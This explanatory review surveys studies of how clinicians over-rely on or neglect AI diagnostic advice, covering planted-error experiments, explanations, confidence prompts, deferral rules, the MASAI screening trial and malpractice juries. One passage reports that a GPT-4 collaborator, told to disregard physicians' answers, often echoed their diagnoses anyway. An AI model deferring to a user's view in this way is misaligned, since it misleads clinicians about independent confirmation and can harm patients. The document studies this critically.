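Other research has found that the source of advice does matter. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which participants with a negative view of AI accepted advice more often if they thought it came from a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites work by Madhavan and Wiegmann in which people penalised a machine more heavily than a human expert for the same error rate. Both suggest that clinicians may sometimes be less likely to follow wrong advice from AI than from a colleague.

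Even if the source of the advice makes no difference in a single case, AI could still cause more errors overall. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague, and can then discuss it. An AI tool may supply an answer for every patient before the physician has formed a view.

The objection is stronger when applied to remedies. If physicians tend to anchor on any suggested diagnosis and then look for evidence that fits it, a course about AI doesn't address the main cause.

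### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Most experiments so far show clinicians following AI too readily. But *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) concludes that radiologists gave AI too little weight.

In this study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays and estimated the probability of each of several conditions. A real algorithm estimated the same probabilities, and the researchers planted no errors in its output. Sometimes the radiologists had only the X-ray, and sometimes they also had the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

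The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing the clinical history did. They did adjust their probability estimates towards the AI's predictions. This made them more accurate when the prediction was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. The predictions also made radiologists who were unsure of their own reading more accurate and confident ones less accurate.

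To find out how much weight the radiologists gave the AI, Agarwal and colleagues needed to know what each radiologist thought without it. In one version of the experiment, radiologists read the same X-ray with and without AI, at least two weeks apart. In another, they always assessed the X-ray without AI before assessing it with AI.

The researchers also needed to know how much the radiologists *should* have changed their minds. They took the readings made without AI and used a machine-learning model to estimate how likely the condition was, given both the radiologist's probability and the AI's. An ideal reasoner who saw both would give this estimate, so the researchers could then compare it with what radiologists reported when they saw the AI's prediction.

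They described the gap with a version of Bayes' rule that allows for misplaced weight. In simplified form:

$$\log(\text{odds with AI}) = b \times \log(\text{odds from own reading}) + a \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction})$$

For an ideal reasoner, *a* and *b* both equal 1. If *a* is smaller than *b*, the person gives the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which is called automation neglect.

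For example, suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 0.25. The AI's prediction has a likelihood ratio of 16, so the odds should rise to 4, a probability of 80%. If she gives the prediction half its proper weight (*a* = 0.5), she in effect treats the ratio as 4, the square root of 16. The odds then rise to 1, and she reports 50%.

A radiologist who adjusts her assessment too little in response to the AI's prediction still does better with the AI than without it, so this error alone can't explain why the predictions sometimes made radiologists less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also made a second error, treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading even though both came partly from the same image.

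Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist puts the chance at 60% because of a faint shadow. The AI's estimate is also 60%, based on the same shadow. If the AI has added nothing new, she should stay at 60%. But if she treats its prediction as separate evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 13.5, her estimate rises to 95%. Even if she gives it half the weight that separate evidence would deserve, her estimate rises to about 85%. So a radiologist can underweight the AI's prediction and still become far too confident because of it.

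Agarwal and colleagues leave open why the radiologists made these errors. They may have reasoned badly, or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the AI could do. A radiologist who has seen no evidence of a tool's accuracy has some reason to give it little weight. That would still be automation neglect, but information about the tool might correct it. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* also found automation neglect in its experiment, so the result doesn't depend on one group of radiologists.

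There is similar evidence for LLMs. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use an LLM with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to Jackson and colleagues, access to the LLM didn't improve the physicians' performance, even though the LLM did better than they did. The physicians may have rejected its answers, or they may not have asked it the right questions.

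Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, at least while radiologists combine the AI's assessment with their own so poorly. If radiologists combined the two correctly, they should read many more cases with AI.

### How over-reliance and neglect can both be real

Clinicians can follow wrong advice too often and still give AI too little weight overall. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the clinician and the tool disagreed in 26, and the tool was right in 18 of those.

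Suppose she can't tell which of the tool's results are wrong and settles each disagreement by a coin toss. She accepts 4 of the 8 wrong results, so an experiment that tested only wrong advice would find over-reliance of 50%. She also rejects 9 of the 18 right results, so her final accuracy is 85%, below the tool's 90%. An experiment that measured her average performance would find that she gave the tool too little weight. Both findings would correctly describe the same behaviour.

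*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a small experiment in which 59 nurses and 9 physicians were asked to accept or reject an AI recommendation in each of 21 written cases. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones, or 13% excluding cases in which time ran out before they answered.

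Overall, the participants made the right choice 66% of the time. Always accepting the recommendation would have been right 48% of the time and always rejecting it 52%, so the participants could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They reported trusting the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but often accepted them anyway.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

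*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians correct a wrong belief about an AI system once they see what happens to their patients. Its two online experiments involved 223 people who said they were physicians. The task concerned response to treatment, not diagnosis, but it raises the same question about learning from results.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI system had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. At the end, the physician rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each group. The labels were uninformative, because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

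| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| Gave the drug to patients labelled highly sensitive | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to patients labelled less sensitive | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rating for highly sensitive patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rating for less sensitive patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
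| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, the physicians treated the "highly sensitive" patients more often and still thought at the end that the drug worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, yet the physicians rated it as fairly effective. An earlier version with members of the public had produced the same pattern, so medical training did not prevent the mistake.

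In the first experiment, the physicians' own choices made the labels look accurate. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. To discover the error, a physician had to compare only the patients in each group who had received the drug. A diagnostic tool could mislead clinicians in a similar way if doctors test flagged patients more thoroughly and so find more disease in them.

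This can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment 70% of patients in both groups recovered, whatever the physicians did. The physicians may have remembered how many patients recovered after taking the drug, which was about 16 in one group and 8 in the other.

The evidence against the labels was also weaker than it may seem. A typical physician in the first experiment treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With so few patients, chance could produce a gap of almost 30 percentage points between the groups' recovery rates. Someone who assumed that experts had tested the AI could reasonably keep believing the labels meant something. Vinas and colleagues told participants nothing about how well the system had performed, and accept that deferring to it may have been sensible in the circumstances.

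The ratings of the useless drug are harder to defend. A typical physician saw about 35 patients who took the drug and 25 who didn't, and both groups recovered at the same rate. Some physicians may have misunderstood the scale and answered with the share of treated patients who recovered, which was 70%. That would explain a high rating but not why the rating depended on the label.

Direct feedback didn't clearly help in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues either. Participants learned after each case whether the recommendation had been right, but the difference between their trust in right and wrong recommendations didn't clearly grow over the 21 cases. Each case involved a different patient and problem, though, so learning that one recommendation was wrong may not have helped much in judging the next.

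### What experience changes

In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, experience mattered mainly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Radiologists at all three experience levels scored about 80% when the suggestion was right, but very experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when it was wrong. Only five very experienced radiologists took part. Participants didn't also read the mammograms without AI, so it isn't clear whether the very experienced group was more sceptical of AI or simply better at reading mammograms.

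The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which had many more participants, also suggests that experience helps protect against wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, radiologists still gave the right diagnosis about half the time, compared with about 38% for the other physicians. But the protection is only partial. The screening readers in the study by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed many more of the cancers that the software had missed.

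Gaube and colleagues also report large differences between individuals. About 28% of the radiologists gave the right diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, and another 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times. This split is close to what chance would produce if all the radiologists were equally susceptible to wrong advice. If each had a 50% chance of being right each time, 25% would be right both times and 25% wrong both times. Two cases per person are also too few to identify anyone as especially susceptible.

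Jackson and colleagues found mixed results on whether experts or less experienced clinicians benefit more from AI. Nine studies found similar improvements for both, six found that less experienced clinicians improved more, and two found that experts did. Five studies found that experts agreed with AI less often, while another five found no clear relationship.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because whether a clinician gains by relying more on AI depends on how her accuracy compares with the tool's, as in the earlier example of the novice and the expert. Jackson and colleagues suggest that trust may therefore be about right for each group as a whole, while individual clinicians still struggle to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

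### From planted errors to real patients

In most of these experiments, the AI's advice was wrong far more often than a hospital would knowingly accept, because researchers included enough errors to study.

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 (30%), after 10 right suggestions |
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 (47%) |
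| Qazi and colleagues, flawed group | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 (52%) |

A high rate of AI errors in an experiment exaggerates the total harm. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, each error appeared to lower the score on that case by about 23 points. Errors occurred in half of the cases, so the average score fell by about 12 points. If physicians responded to each error in the same way, an error rate of 5% would lower the average by about 1 point.

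Participants who often see wrong advice in these experiments may respond to it differently from clinicians who rarely see it. Frequent errors give people a reason to be suspicious, while a clinician whose tool is right 19 times out of 20 may stop looking for mistakes. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the radiologist Paola Clauser, who thinks that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. These experiments may therefore overstate the total harm from wrong advice but understate the chance that a clinician will follow a particular wrong result.

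The low stakes of an experiment also make its results harder to apply to clinical practice. In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants lost ten points in a game when they made a mistake. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that people may have read the X-rays less carefully online than they would at work. A clinician with a real patient has more chances to catch an error, because she can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague.

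Accountability doesn't always make clinicians check AI advice more carefully. In the RSNA press release, Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions may be less prone to automation bias. But in the NHS interviews described earlier, accountability led radiographers to go along with flags they doubted. Clinicians also work under time pressure. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which a time limit made clinicians less accurate without AI, while those with AI relied on it and stayed accurate. This reliance helps when the AI is right, but makes clinicians more likely to accept its errors.

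Jackson and colleagues reviewed 45 studies, of which only 2 took place in real clinical settings and only one followed clinicians' decisions with AI over time. They also cite two trials in real care where clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement, and patients' outcomes didn't change. That is closer to neglecting the AI's advice than to the over-reliance found in most of the experiments with planted errors. Researchers can't ethically give clinicians deliberately wrong advice about real patients, so to measure over-reliance in practice they have to wait for a tool to make its own mistakes and then establish the correct diagnosis.

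## Trials of ways to make reliance more selective

A method makes reliance more selective if it leads clinicians to accept fewer of the AI's wrong results without accepting fewer of its right ones. A trial that measures only overall accuracy can't show this, because accuracy can rise for other reasons.

The clinician in the earlier example settles disagreements with a tool by coin toss. They disagree on 26 of 100 cases, the tool is right in 18 of those, and her final accuracy is 85%. The table shows the effects that three different changes in her behaviour would have.

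| Change | Right results accepted, of 18 | Wrong results accepted, of 8 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 85% |
| Follows the tool more often, whatever it shows | 12.6 | 5.6 | 87% |
| Follows the tool less often, whatever it shows | 5.4 | 2.4 | 83% |
| Rejects more wrong results only | 9 | 2.4 | 86.6% |

Only the last change makes her more selective, yet she gains slightly more by following the tool more often, whether it is right or wrong. In an experiment with many planted errors, the tool may be wrong in most of its disagreements with clinicians, and following it less often would then look like the improvement. Trials therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, but few have done so.

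### Explanations

The best-known test of explanations, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), predates the use of chatbots for diagnosis. It included 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each worked through nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Six cases came with an AI prediction, and about half of the clinicians also saw an explanation, shown as a heat map over the chest X-ray.

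The researchers deliberately biased some of the models. The ordinary models raised clinicians' accuracy above its unaided level by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The difference between those two declines could easily be due to chance.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps showed the biased models using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. These clinicians were not radiologists, so they had to notice that the highlighted patch was in an odd place and realise that this counted against the prediction.

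Specialists may not gain much from such maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans three times. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a map of the areas that influenced it. The improvement from adding the map was not statistically significant, and the surgeons had already seen the scans twice before they got the map.

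The same review gives a high rating to an experiment that randomly assigned 118 people to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual explanations, which show how an image would have to change for the AI to give a different answer, received the highest ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, and these ratings do not measure whether they would reject a wrong answer. An explanation that people trust more could lead them to accept more wrong answers.

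LLMs can explain their diagnoses, and this improved results in at least one experiment. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports 2,020 assessments by radiologists of patient cases with images. Some radiologists worked without an LLM. Others saw an LLM's diagnosis alone, a comparison of several possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation of the diagnosis.

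Radiologists who saw the LLM's step-by-step account were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2% higher than with no LLM, 7.2% higher than with the diagnosis alone, and 9.7% higher than with the comparison of possible diagnoses. If these are percentage points, the diagnosis alone added about 5 points over no LLM and the comparison only about 2.5, so adding text to the diagnosis did not always improve accuracy. An account of the reasoning gives radiologists statements to check against the image, whereas a list of alternatives leaves them to choose between the diagnoses.

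Overall accuracy could rise just because the radiologists had become more willing to accept the LLM's answers, whether right or wrong. That would match the second row of the table above, not the fourth.

A dermatology experiment published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 separated right advice from wrong, at least for its lay participants. They and primary care physicians looked at pictures of skin lesions with an AI prediction, which was shown alone, with an LLM's written explanation, or with pictures of similar conditions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the results.

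Written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than the other formats did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and by 14.6% with the prediction alone. The explanations made people rely more on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and often made them more confident in wrong answers.

The physicians were harder to sway when an explanation conflicted with their own judgement. Their accuracy rose by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. But with explanations, their confidence corresponded more closely to whether they were right, which could help if they sent the cases they were unsure about to a dermatologist.

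These results conflict less if an explanation helps mainly when the reader can check it. A radiologist told that fluid has collected at the base of the left lung can look there. The dermatology explanations often relied on features that were ambiguous or hard to see, so even a careful reader might be unable to refute them, and a lay reader wouldn't know which features mattered. The heat maps in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues highlighted the areas of the image that influenced the model's output but didn't describe what was there.

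The type of task probably matters too. An explanation of a scan can cite several separate findings for clinicians to check, while a photograph of one lesion offers fewer. This account fits the results but remains a conjecture, because the experiments also differed in their participants, AI accuracy and outcome measures. Researchers could test it by giving the same clinicians checkable and uncheckable explanations for both right and wrong AI diagnoses.

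### Accuracy figures and traffic lights

Instead of explaining each answer, a tool can tell the clinician how likely the answer is to be right. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in Pakistan, after an earlier trial had shown that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice. The 72 physicians in the new trial had also completed training. They worked through six written cases, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could open or ignore. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

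Half of the physicians saw the recommendations alone. For the other half, opening a recommendation also brought up a two-part prompt. The first part gave ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a rating and a traffic light for that particular recommendation, which the researchers produced in three steps:

1. Three LLMs from different companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
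2. The researchers averaged the three ratings.
3. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if it was 100%.

If ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets were 90%, for example, an average rating of 88% would produce a red light and one of 95% an orange light. A red light would therefore mean that the raters' average confidence in the recommendation was lower than ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets, not that the recommendation was probably wrong.

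Physicians who saw the prompt scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the prompt helped in the trial, but the abstract gives only the average over all six cases. The same average could come from several combinations of effects on how physicians handled right and wrong AI advice, and these have very different implications for a clinic where the AI is wrong less often than in the trial.

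| Effect on cases with wrong advice | Effect on cases with right advice | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 points | None | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +20.0 points | −4.8 points | +7.6 | −3.6 |
| +10.2 points | +5.0 points | +7.6 | +5.3 |

In the first row, the prompt meets the test of selective reliance, but it makes little difference when errors are rare. In the second, it also makes physicians suspicious of correct advice, and does more harm than good unless more than about 19% of the advice is wrong. In the third, an orange or green light also encourages physicians to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected. The researchers could use the trial's data to find out which row is closest to what happened, because they know which three recommendations contained errors.

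The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the traffic light to detect. The researchers inserted them into a recommendation, so other LLMs might detect that they were out of place. Other LLMs could share an error that ChatGPT makes by itself, and one of the three raters was the same model that wrote the recommendations. On the radiology cases in RadLE 2.0, several leading models gave wrong diagnoses with high confidence. If all three raters are confidently wrong together, the light could stay orange or even turn green.

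The trial tested both parts of the prompt together, so it can't show which part worked. This matters to hospitals because a fixed line of text about accuracy takes almost no resources, while a traffic light needs three more LLM assessments for each recommendation. The prompt can influence only physicians who open the advice. In the project's earlier trial, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

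A trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco, is better suited to the question. It varies how the AI's probability appears on screen, including whether it comes with a 95% confidence interval. Each participant sees accurate predictions for half of the cases and misleading ones for the other half. The researchers plan to test whether a format's effect on participants' accuracy depends on whether the prediction was accurate or misleading.

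### Whether the AI or the clinician goes first

Many clinicians in interviews preferred to form their own view before looking at an AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared this order with its opposite. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to work with a doctor on a diagnosis. The doctor and the AI were each supposed to assess the case separately. The AI then produced a table of the diagnoses either had proposed, with the evidence for and against each, and the doctor could discuss it before giving a final answer.

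The trial included 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, who had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group of 27 saw the AI's assessment first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using conventional resources, such as medical reference sites, and then entered them into the AI along with the case. Two physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from.

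| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI consulted second | 82% |
| AI consulted first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The abstract's figure of 90% for the AI alone appears to be the median rounded up. The average in the table comes from only 30 of the AI's answers.

Physicians who consulted the AI first and those who consulted it second both did better than physicians with conventional resources. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher than the AI-second group, but this difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from about 2 points in favour of consulting the AI second to 8 points in favour of consulting it first, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer most likely to affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher, which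 was significant.

This result may not count against the advice to form a view first, because the AI scored well above the physicians, so anything that drew them towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. With a less accurate AI, the same pull would lower them. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors or report results separately for right and wrong advice, so the trial can't show which order makes physicians better at rejecting the AI's mistakes.

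When physicians worked through a case alone and then consulted the AI, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases and fell in 12. Most of the falls were by a single point. A fall could mean that a physician followed wrong advice or misunderstood correct advice. Some of the improvement could have come simply from taking a second look at the case.

Another problem with asking the AI second was that it tended to agree with the physician. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had received them beforehand, compared with 3% where it had not. The AI had instructions to disregard the physician's answers when making its own assessment, but it did not always do so.

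When the AI sees the physician's answer before giving its own, agreement is weak evidence that she is right, because the AI may just be repeating her answer. It is also less likely to suggest something she missed. A better design would have the software send the AI only the case, store its assessment, and then show each the other's answer. This would keep both first judgements independent and provide the data researchers need to measure reliance.

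Physicians may not notice such failures. The AI left out the joint table in 10% of cases where it was consulted second. In another case, it said a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F (37.6°C) had a fever, and corrected itself only when a physician objected. Yet 96% to 97% of participants agreed that seeing its recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

Everett and colleagues attribute the gains to tailoring the AI for collaboration. They point to the earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, which used the same cases and ordinary ChatGPT. UVA Health's *Does AI Improve Doctors’ Diagnoses?* reports that the median scores in that trial were 76.3% for physicians with ChatGPT, 73.7% for physicians without it, and more than 92% for ChatGPT alone. So the physicians in the earlier trial had an equally strong AI but gained much less from it.

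Tailoring is a plausible reason, but the two trials also differed in their participants and instructions. About 32% of participants in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one. The later trial's instructions ensured that every physician entered the whole case, while participants in the earlier trial could ask whatever they liked. To separate these causes, a trial would have to randomly assign physicians to the tailored AI or the ordinary one.

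*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an AI that listened to simulated consultations and made suggestions while the doctor was still talking to the patient. A wrong suggestion at that stage could influence which questions the doctor asks next, and so whether the doctor learns the facts needed to correct it. Researchers can't observe this effect with written cases, which supply all the facts at the start.

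### How a deferral rule works

All these methods leave the clinician to decide, case by case, whether to follow the AI. A hospital can instead set a rule in advance that makes the AI's answer final in some cases and refers the rest to a clinician.

CoDoC, which Google researchers described in Nature Medicine in 2023, learns such a rule from past cases. It works with an existing AI tool and needs no access to the images. A simplified version of the method has five steps:

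1. Collect past cases that have the AI's score, a clinician's reading made without the AI, and the correct diagnosis.
2. Group the cases by the AI's score.
3. Within each group, compare how well the AI and the clinicians did, giving missed disease and false alarms whatever weight the hospital chooses.
4. Let the AI decide in the groups where it did better, and defer to a clinician in the groups where the clinicians did better.
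5. Test the rule on cases that played no part in steps 1 to 4.

For a new patient, the rule needs only the AI's score. An invented example of 1,000 cases shows how the rule can improve on both the AI and the clinicians.

| AI's score | Cases | AI correct | Clinicians correct | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 600 | 99% | 96% | AI |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 250 | 70% | 86% | Clinician |
| Above 0.7 | 150 | 94% | 88% | AI |

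The AI alone would be right in 91% of these cases, and the clinicians alone in 92.3%. Under the rule, 95% of the decisions would be right, and clinicians would read only a quarter of the cases. The rule uses the fact that the AI is less accurate on mid-range scores, so no clinician has to judge whether the AI is right about a particular patient.

In a test on past mammograms from the UK, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual system of two readers with arbitration, without missing more cancers. It also reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of five commercial tools. A deferral rule can't add much to a tool whose scores don't indicate when a clinician would do better.

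These tests compared decisions that clinicians had already made, and one assumption behind them, that the AI's score keeps the same meaning, could fail in use. If a new scanner caused the AI to give diseased patients scores below 0.2, no clinician would review their cases. The rule protects patients from the AI's errors only when its score indicates uncertainty.

The other assumption is that clinicians read the deferred cases as well as they did when they read every case. They might read these cases more carefully, but a day of only difficult cases could also tire them. In the example, if their accuracy on deferred cases fell from 86% to 75%, overall accuracy would fall from 95% to about 92%, no better than having clinicians read every case.

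### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a breast-screening trial in Sweden, tested a more cautious rule on real patients, using an AI risk score to determine whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this approach or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The scores ranged from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

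The final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, include interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. Without this follow-up, nobody could know how many cancers the radiologists and the AI had both missed.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
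| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings. The trial met its goal of showing that interval cancers were not appreciably more common with AI. The rate was 12% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't show that AI prevents interval cancers.

The two groups were almost the same size. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused harm. All of them count as successes when sensitivity is calculated, so its rise from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit. Later screening rounds should help show how many were worth finding early.

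MASAI is much stronger evidence than an experiment on old images because radiologists made real decisions and researchers followed the women afterwards. But radiologists in the AI group saw risk scores, as well as marks on suspicious areas in the higher-risk mammograms, so the extra detection could have come from these aids, the allocation rule or both. The trial also doesn't show how often radiologists followed a wrong mark, or whether a low score made the single reader less careful.

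### Separate roles for AI and radiologists

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argue for dividing the work more generally. In an editorial summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they contend that radiologists who use AI as an assistant don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. Some disregard its suggestions and others rely on them too much. They think clear roles would avoid this problem, and propose three ways to assign them:

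- The AI goes first, for example by preparing the patient's history from the health record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first and makes the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The system allocates cases according to how complex and clear they are. The AI handles some alone, a radiologist handles others alone, and they share the rest.

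A hospital could combine these approaches. In the editorial's example, a trauma centre has AI read chest X-rays first overnight but has the radiologist read first when teaching trainees.

In the first two arrangements, the physician and the AI have different tasks, so there are fewer direct disagreements to settle than in the two orders that Everett and colleagues tested, where both answered the same question. Errors can still pass from one task to the next. If the AI's summary omits a patient's earlier cancer, the radiologist may read the scan with the wrong expectations and never open the full record to check.

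The third arrangement has the most experimental support. Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after finding that radiologists were poor at combining an AI's predictions with their own readings. If a radiologist can't tell which AI results to follow, a rule based on thousands of past cases may do better. The rule also saves time, whereas properly checking every AI result adds to a radiologist's work.

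The main objection to using a rule to allocate scans between the AI and radiologists is that someone still has to decide when to rely on the AI. That decision moves from the radiologist to whoever writes the rule, who then needs the evidence the radiologist would otherwise have had to find. A radiologist working with a poor AI assistant can still catch some of its mistakes, but if the AI clears a scan alone, there may be nobody to catch them until the patient becomes ill.

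*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study by Moshina and colleagues, who proposed that an AI read each scan first and that radiologists read only those it rates as high-risk. In past data from 30,724 examinations, this would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 women, that is about 16 missed cancers per 100,000 women.

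Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many cancers the AI would find that double reading misses. The interval cancers in MASAI show that double reading does miss some, and an AI might detect more than 16 of those. But radiologists would still have to recognise these cancers on the flagged scans, and a study of past examinations can't show whether they would. MASAI doesn't settle this either, because a radiologist read every mammogram in that trial. Its 44% reduction in reading workload came from removing the second reader, while the larger reduction proposed in Norway depends on removing the first as well.

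The proof also requires many patients, since even 3,000 cleared scans with no missed cancers would be compatible with a true rate of one missed cancer per 1,000 cleared scans. The hospital could count the misses only after interval cancers appeared, and by then the vendor might have changed the software.

Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes in real clinics to measure accuracy and patients' outcomes as well as efficiency, and for hospitals to share the results openly. They also want independent bodies to certify AI systems for clinical use, because they think judging how a tool fits into a hospital's work goes beyond what the US Food and Drug Administration traditionally regulates.

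A screening programme could also gather the evidence in stages, starting with a rule like MASAI's and recording how often the single reader finds a cancer on a low-scoring mammogram. Those are the cancers the programme would miss if it removed that reader. The count would be too low if low scores made the reader less careful, so the programme could hide the score for a random selection of mammograms and compare the two groups.

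## Liability studies and rules on oversight

A clinician who follows a tool selectively will sometimes reject a correct result, and a patient who is harmed may sue. The patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Whether there was a breach depends on what a competent doctor would have done in the circumstances. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain that in the United States a lay jury usually decides this after hearing experts chosen by each side, while German judges rely heavily on independent, court-appointed experts.

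### Mock juries and missed diagnoses

In a study published in NEJM AI, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested how an AI result affects jurors' view of a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that participants read about a radiologist who was being sued after missing an abnormality, which was bleeding in the brain in one case and lung cancer in the other. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the 1,334 participants were US adults who answered yes or no to the single question "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?"

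The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions of each case:

- the radiologist worked without AI;
- the AI also found nothing;
- the AI found nothing, and participants learned its error rate;
- the AI flagged the abnormality;
- the AI flagged the abnormality, and participants learned its error rate.

When the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, and participants knew nothing about the AI's error rate, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that both figures were higher than when the AI had also missed the abnormality. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that participants were also harsher on a radiologist who contradicted the AI than on one who made the same mistake without AI. He suspects that people overestimate AI's accuracy.

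AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* lists 652 participants for the brain bleed case and 682 for the cancer case. Each case had five versions, so each percentage probably comes from about 130 people, and chance alone could move it by 7 or 8 points in either direction.

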